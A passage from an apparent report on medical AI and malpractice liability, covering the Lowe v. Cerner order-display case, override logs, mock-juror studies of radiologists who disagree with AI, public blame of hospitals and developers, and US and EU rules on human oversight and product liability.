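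Boranian asks why general usability standards should count when the vendor had met the certification criteria that specifically applied to it. He also worries that a patient's lawyer can always propose a safer version, because software can always be better. The second concern is fair for many possible lawsuits, but in this one a screen showed the wrong time, which is very different from lacking an improvement.

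Cerner had also received a complaint in 2009 from a physician at another hospital, who said the software had moved the start of a patient's medication to the next morning. Cerner responded by making the start time brighter on that hospital's screens. The majority thought a jury could conclude from this that Cerner knew of the danger and should have told other users, including Booth as well as the hospital that bought the software.

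Cerner blamed the injury on Booth, the nurses and the hospital's configuration. The majority replied that under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, and everyone whose negligence contributed to it is liable. Cerner could escape liability on this ground only by proving that someone else's negligence was the sole cause. This reasoning resembles the moral point about two people pushing a car off a cliff.

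Judge Wilkinson dissented. He called it a "many hands" case in which Cerner's were the most remote, and thought Lowe had sued the company because it could pay. Staff had used the software for six years without a similar accident, and the list had displayed the correct start time. His best argument is about causation. The anaesthesiologist had separately written a note asking for continuous monitoring, and staff didn't act on it. If they would also have ignored a correct order from Booth, the misleading screen made no difference. But a handwritten note is easier to overlook than an active order in the record, so missing the note doesn't show that staff would have ignored the order.

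The judges disagreed partly about which kind of control mattered, though neither opinion uses the term. Wilkinson emphasised that Booth could have read the right time on a screen. The majority gave more weight to what she could reasonably have been expected to notice after the previous screen showed her a different time. Booth had the authority to order immediate monitoring and believed she had done so. She had less control than she thought because she didn't know the software had changed her order.

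The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts in the circuit, and it established only that a jury should hear the evidence. No verdict or settlement with Cerner appears to have been widely reported since. Boranian notes that nobody in the case seems to have questioned whether the software was a product.

Wilkinson also mentions that the earlier settlement fell within Virginia's limits on malpractice claims. Such limits give a badly injured patient a reason to sue the vendor as well, even if the hospital had most of the control.

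### What a logged override can prove

In *Lowe*, the software's list showed a start time of 10 am, and Booth had signed it. Anyone reading only that list would conclude that she had ordered monitoring for the next morning. She had to explain in her testimony that she had relied on the earlier screen and hadn't seen the change.

An override log has similar limits. It can show that the record displayed a warfarin warning at 2:14 am, that the doctor closed it and which reason the doctor selected, but not that the doctor read the warning, understood it or had time to act on it. A patient's lawyer can still use the log to tell a jury that the doctor had a warning and went ahead.

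The reason recorded for the override can help or hurt the doctor, depending on what happened next. If the doctor selected "will monitor INR" and ordered the test for the following morning, the log is good evidence of a considered plan. If no test followed, the same entry suggests the doctor knew what to do and forgot. A very quick click suggests the doctor didn't read the warning, but whether that was careless depends on how many similar warnings had been useless.

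Logs can also be evidence against the hospital. Suppose doctors dismissed an alert 9,700 times out of 10,000 last year, and the committee responsible for it saw the figures. The hospital could hardly claim not to know that doctors might miss a true alert. A single complaint from 2009 was enough to raise the question of what Cerner knew. But to show that the overrides were wrong, a lawyer would also need a review of those patients' cases. A hospital that fears lawsuits may therefore prefer not to do such a review, unless the law keeps the results out of court.

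### Disagreeing with an AI that was right

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues have studied how the public judges radiologists who use AI. Each participant acts as a mock juror, reading about an invented malpractice case and deciding alone whether the radiologist is at fault.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 participants read about one radiologist who missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient and another who missed a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

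A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, also used a case involving a brain bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that could make a brain bleed worse, so a radiologist first checks the CT scan for bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

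The researchers randomly assigned 282 adults to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, which the researchers defined as the skill and care radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances.

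The table combines the results that the two experiments reported for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI (2025) | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed (2025) | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong (2025) | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed (2025) | Nearly 75% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once (2026) | 75% |
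| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after (2026) | 53% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. A hospital that introduces an accurate tool can therefore make its radiologists easier to sue. Some clinicians fear being judged against the system, and that fear has a basis, at least among mock jurors.

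Reading the scan twice removed most of this penalty. In the 2026 experiment, 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 after a double reading. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives a p-value of 0.0002, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

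Participants may have been reasonable to treat the two radiologists differently, because negligence concerns the care someone took, and looking twice is more careful than looking once. But both radiologists looked at the scan only once after learning that the AI had flagged it, and both dismissed a correct warning. The extra first reading didn't help the patient in the story, and it may have made that radiologist less open-minded during the second.

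The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of readings from the effect of their order. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion without the AI. A third group, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the flag, would show which explanation is right. The answer matters to hospitals because recording a quick first impression takes much less time than a second full reading.

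In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein leaves each practice to weigh the extra time a double reading takes against the lower liability. It is unknown whether a double reading would protect the radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

Bernstein suspects that people engage in "magical thinking about AI" and assume it is more accurate than it is. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. Their sympathy makes sense because if only 14% of an alert's warnings are true, as in the earlier example of an alert for an uncommon problem, a clinician who dismisses one is usually right. Jurors can easily overlook this if they know only that the warning in their case was true.

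When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they heard about the AI's errors. Magical thinking explains this drop less well, because jurors who thought the AI was perfect should have been most forgiving before they heard about its errors. They may instead have reasoned that if the AI rarely misses a bleed, one that it did miss was probably hard to see, and a competent radiologist could have missed it too.

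A hospital that has measured its tool's accuracy can therefore give its clinicians a better defence. If a doctor dismissed a true alert, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that are false. If the doctor relied on a false all-clear, it is the share of all-clears that are wrong.

### The incentive to agree

Older work supports the same conclusion. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report that American experiments suggest jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's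 advice. Legal scholars had argued instead that physicians who follow unusual advice from an AI would be more exposed to lawsuits.

Clinicians who know this have a reason to follow the AI that is unrelated to the patient. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says of the radiologist's position in Penn State's article, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". A radiologist who doubts the AI's flag can avoid that risk by recommending another scan. The patient then goes through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone shares the cost.

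Jurors' attitudes can therefore reduce clinicians' actual control. If a radiologist expects to be sued for wrongly rejecting the AI's advice but not for wrongly accepting it, the right to reject it gives the radiologist less control. None of these experiments measured whether clinicians change their decisions for this reason.

### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Researchers use invented cases because real ones are hard to study. Most malpractice claims are settled outside the public record, and the rest can take years. But a mock juror's answer differs from a verdict in several ways.

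Participants answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, which could widen the gap between single and double readings. Suppose twelve jurors start with independent opinions and the initial majority always wins. If each juror has a 75% chance of favouring the patient, as with a single reading, at least seven do so in about 95% of juries. If the chance is 53%, as with a double reading, at least seven do so in about 47% of juries, and another 22% are evenly split. Under these assumptions, deliberation would more than double the gap. In real juries the initial majority doesn't always win, and a persuasive juror or an instruction from the judge could also shrink the gap.

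Real jurors also hear much more evidence. Each side would normally call radiologists to testify about whether a competent colleague could have missed the bleed, while Bernstein's participants had only a one-paragraph story and a definition. The participants also judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In *Lowe*, the judges disagreed most sharply about causation, which was in little doubt in the invented case.

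If hospitals learn that jurors dislike single readings, they will probably settle more of those cases and go to trial with the ones that have a stronger defence. The difference in verdicts could then disappear even though jurors' attitudes hadn't changed, and appear in the size of settlements instead.

Tacconelli and colleagues point out that in some countries court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability. Experts are presumably less inclined to think that AI is magic, but they also know what the AI found and what happened to the patient, so hindsight could affect them too.

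The biggest gap in these mock-juror experiments' evidence on control is that none varied how long the radiologist had for the scan or whether they could call a colleague. The disclosed error rates come closest, since jurors can use them to judge how good the clinician's information was. An experiment could easily tell jurors that the radiologist had already dealt with forty false alarms that day. If jurors ignored this, it would be good evidence that they blame people regardless of actual control.

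### How the public blames hospitals and developers

Mock jurors in these studies could only find for or against the radiologist. In other experiments, people could also blame the hospital or the developer.

Choi and colleagues published two such experiments in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* summarises them. In the first, people read about a hospital patient's injury that involved AI, a human doctor or both. They held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when a doctor alone made the error.

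The second experiment compared three ways for physicians and AI to work together. In the "autonomous" form, the AI does the main task with limited oversight from the physician. In the "sequential" form, the physician reviews or builds on the AI's output, as in an AI-first workflow. In the "interactive" form, the physician makes an independent assessment and integrates the AI's input into it. People attributed significantly less responsibility to the hospital in the interactive form and said they would be less likely to complain. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much this would matter to a hospital, and what people say about complaining may not match what they do.

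One practical suggestion from the research is that hospitals could present AI as part of a collaborative process, which is sensible if the collaboration is real. But participants reacted to a description, and a hospital can describe its doctors as closely involved even if they have only a minute to review each result. The hospital would then attract less blame without giving the doctors more control. It is unclear from the summary whether the blame that the hospital avoided fell on the physician instead, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

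In the German study *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,653 people from a sample designed to represent the population. Each read one of 16 versions of a story in which a physician checks an image of a patient's breast for a tumour, with advice from either an AI or a colleague. The advice was right or wrong, and the physician followed or overruled it. Participants then rated the moral responsibility of the six parties involved from 0 (none) to 6 (full). These ratings don't show whom people would hold legally liable.

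The physician was held mainly responsible in every version, with average ratings of around 5. When the diagnosis was wrong and an AI had given the advice, the physician's rating was almost the same whether the physician had followed bad advice or overruled good advice. The developers' rating was much higher when the physician had followed the AI's mistake (3.56) than when the physician had overruled a correct recommendation (1.14). Hospital managers also received more blame when physicians followed wrong advice from an AI (3.19) than from a colleague (2.37).

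People held developers much more responsible for the AI's mistake but still blamed the physician, so they don't seem to treat blame as a fixed amount to divide up.

Differences between the studies may explain why German participants, unlike Bernstein's, weren't noticeably harsher on a physician who overruled a correct AI. Bernstein compared a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI against one whose AI had made the same mistake or who had no AI. All of his participants judged a missed diagnosis, while half of the German stories with a wrong diagnosis involved a tumour that wasn't there. In the German study, the physician's average ratings were also already near 5 out of 6, so participants had little room to blame the physician more.

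Krügel and colleagues also report a responsibility gap. After a wrong diagnosis, the responsibility ratings for all the humans involved totaled 13.70 with an AI adviser and 15.77 with a human one. The researchers worry that misdiagnoses could become easier to tolerate if people assign less responsibility to those who can care about the outcome. However, the AI replaced a human colleague in the stories, which left five humans to rate instead of six. The average rating per human was slightly higher with the AI (2.74) than with the colleague (2.63), so the lower total may only reflect having one fewer person to blame.

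Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 2.72 when the physician followed its mistake. Those who thought machines might one day become conscious blamed it more. A court can't make software pay damages, so blaming the AI does not help the patient legally.

The focus groups in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* help to explain why the physician's rating stays so high. Patients wanted someone they could identify as accountable. "There has to be a physician behind it", one said. Physicians accepted this but pointed out that they don't control how the AI works. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely. *From Assistance to Autonomy* describes a similar split in surveys, where the public mostly blames physicians and physicians more often blame developers and institutions. Both groups have a stake in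 who is blamed, since patients want someone to turn to and physicians want to avoid being sued.

### What the rules require of human oversight

Organisations that deploy software can defend themselves by saying that a human made the decision. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, give the example of a 2023 lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group. Families of deceased patients alleged that its algorithm, nH Predict, had denied care that physicians had approved. The company denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide. A hospital could say the same about a sepsis alert. This defence is much weaker if the law also requires that the human could realistically have decided otherwise.

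In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption in its guidance. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption. Among other conditions, the software must enable clinicians to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on it. Because this condition applies to what the software is intended to do, a warfarin alert could meet it by explaining the interaction and citing the evidence, even if the doctor who receives it at 2 am has no time to read either.

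Federal transparency rules have also focused on information. In December 2023, the US health department issued a rule requiring vendors of certified health record systems to tell users how predictive tools were developed and tested. Two years later, it proposed dropping that requirement. These details could help a hospital choose a model and might help a doctor explain an override to a jury, but they don't give anyone more time or authority to override the model.

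The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies the AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For AI in medical devices, these duties apply from August 2027 at the earliest.

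This requirement is close to the definition of actual control used in this report. It covers skill, information and authority, and "support" could include enough time, though the Act doesn't say so. The Act also doesn't mention what happens to people who override the system and turn out to be wrong. A hospital could comply on paper by naming a senior doctor as the overseer while a nurse like Adam Hart receives the alert and the protocol, so an inspector would have to check who can actually stop the treatment.

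The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets patients seek compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It explicitly treats software as a product, which is still in doubt in American law. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't cover most of the software that hospitals already use.

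The Directive contains no test of whether the clinician had control. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so evidence that busy doctors sign long lists of orders without scrolling could be relevant. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a clinician's mistake contributed to the injury. In a case like Taylor's, Cerner would be liable only if its product was defective, but Booth's failure to scroll wouldn't lower the compensation.

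The Directive mostly doesn't cover hospitals. It treats a company or institution that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but choosing a 10 am default from the options a vendor provides probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. A patient harmed by the hospital's choice of settings would usually have to sue under national negligence law and prove that the hospital should have chosen differently.
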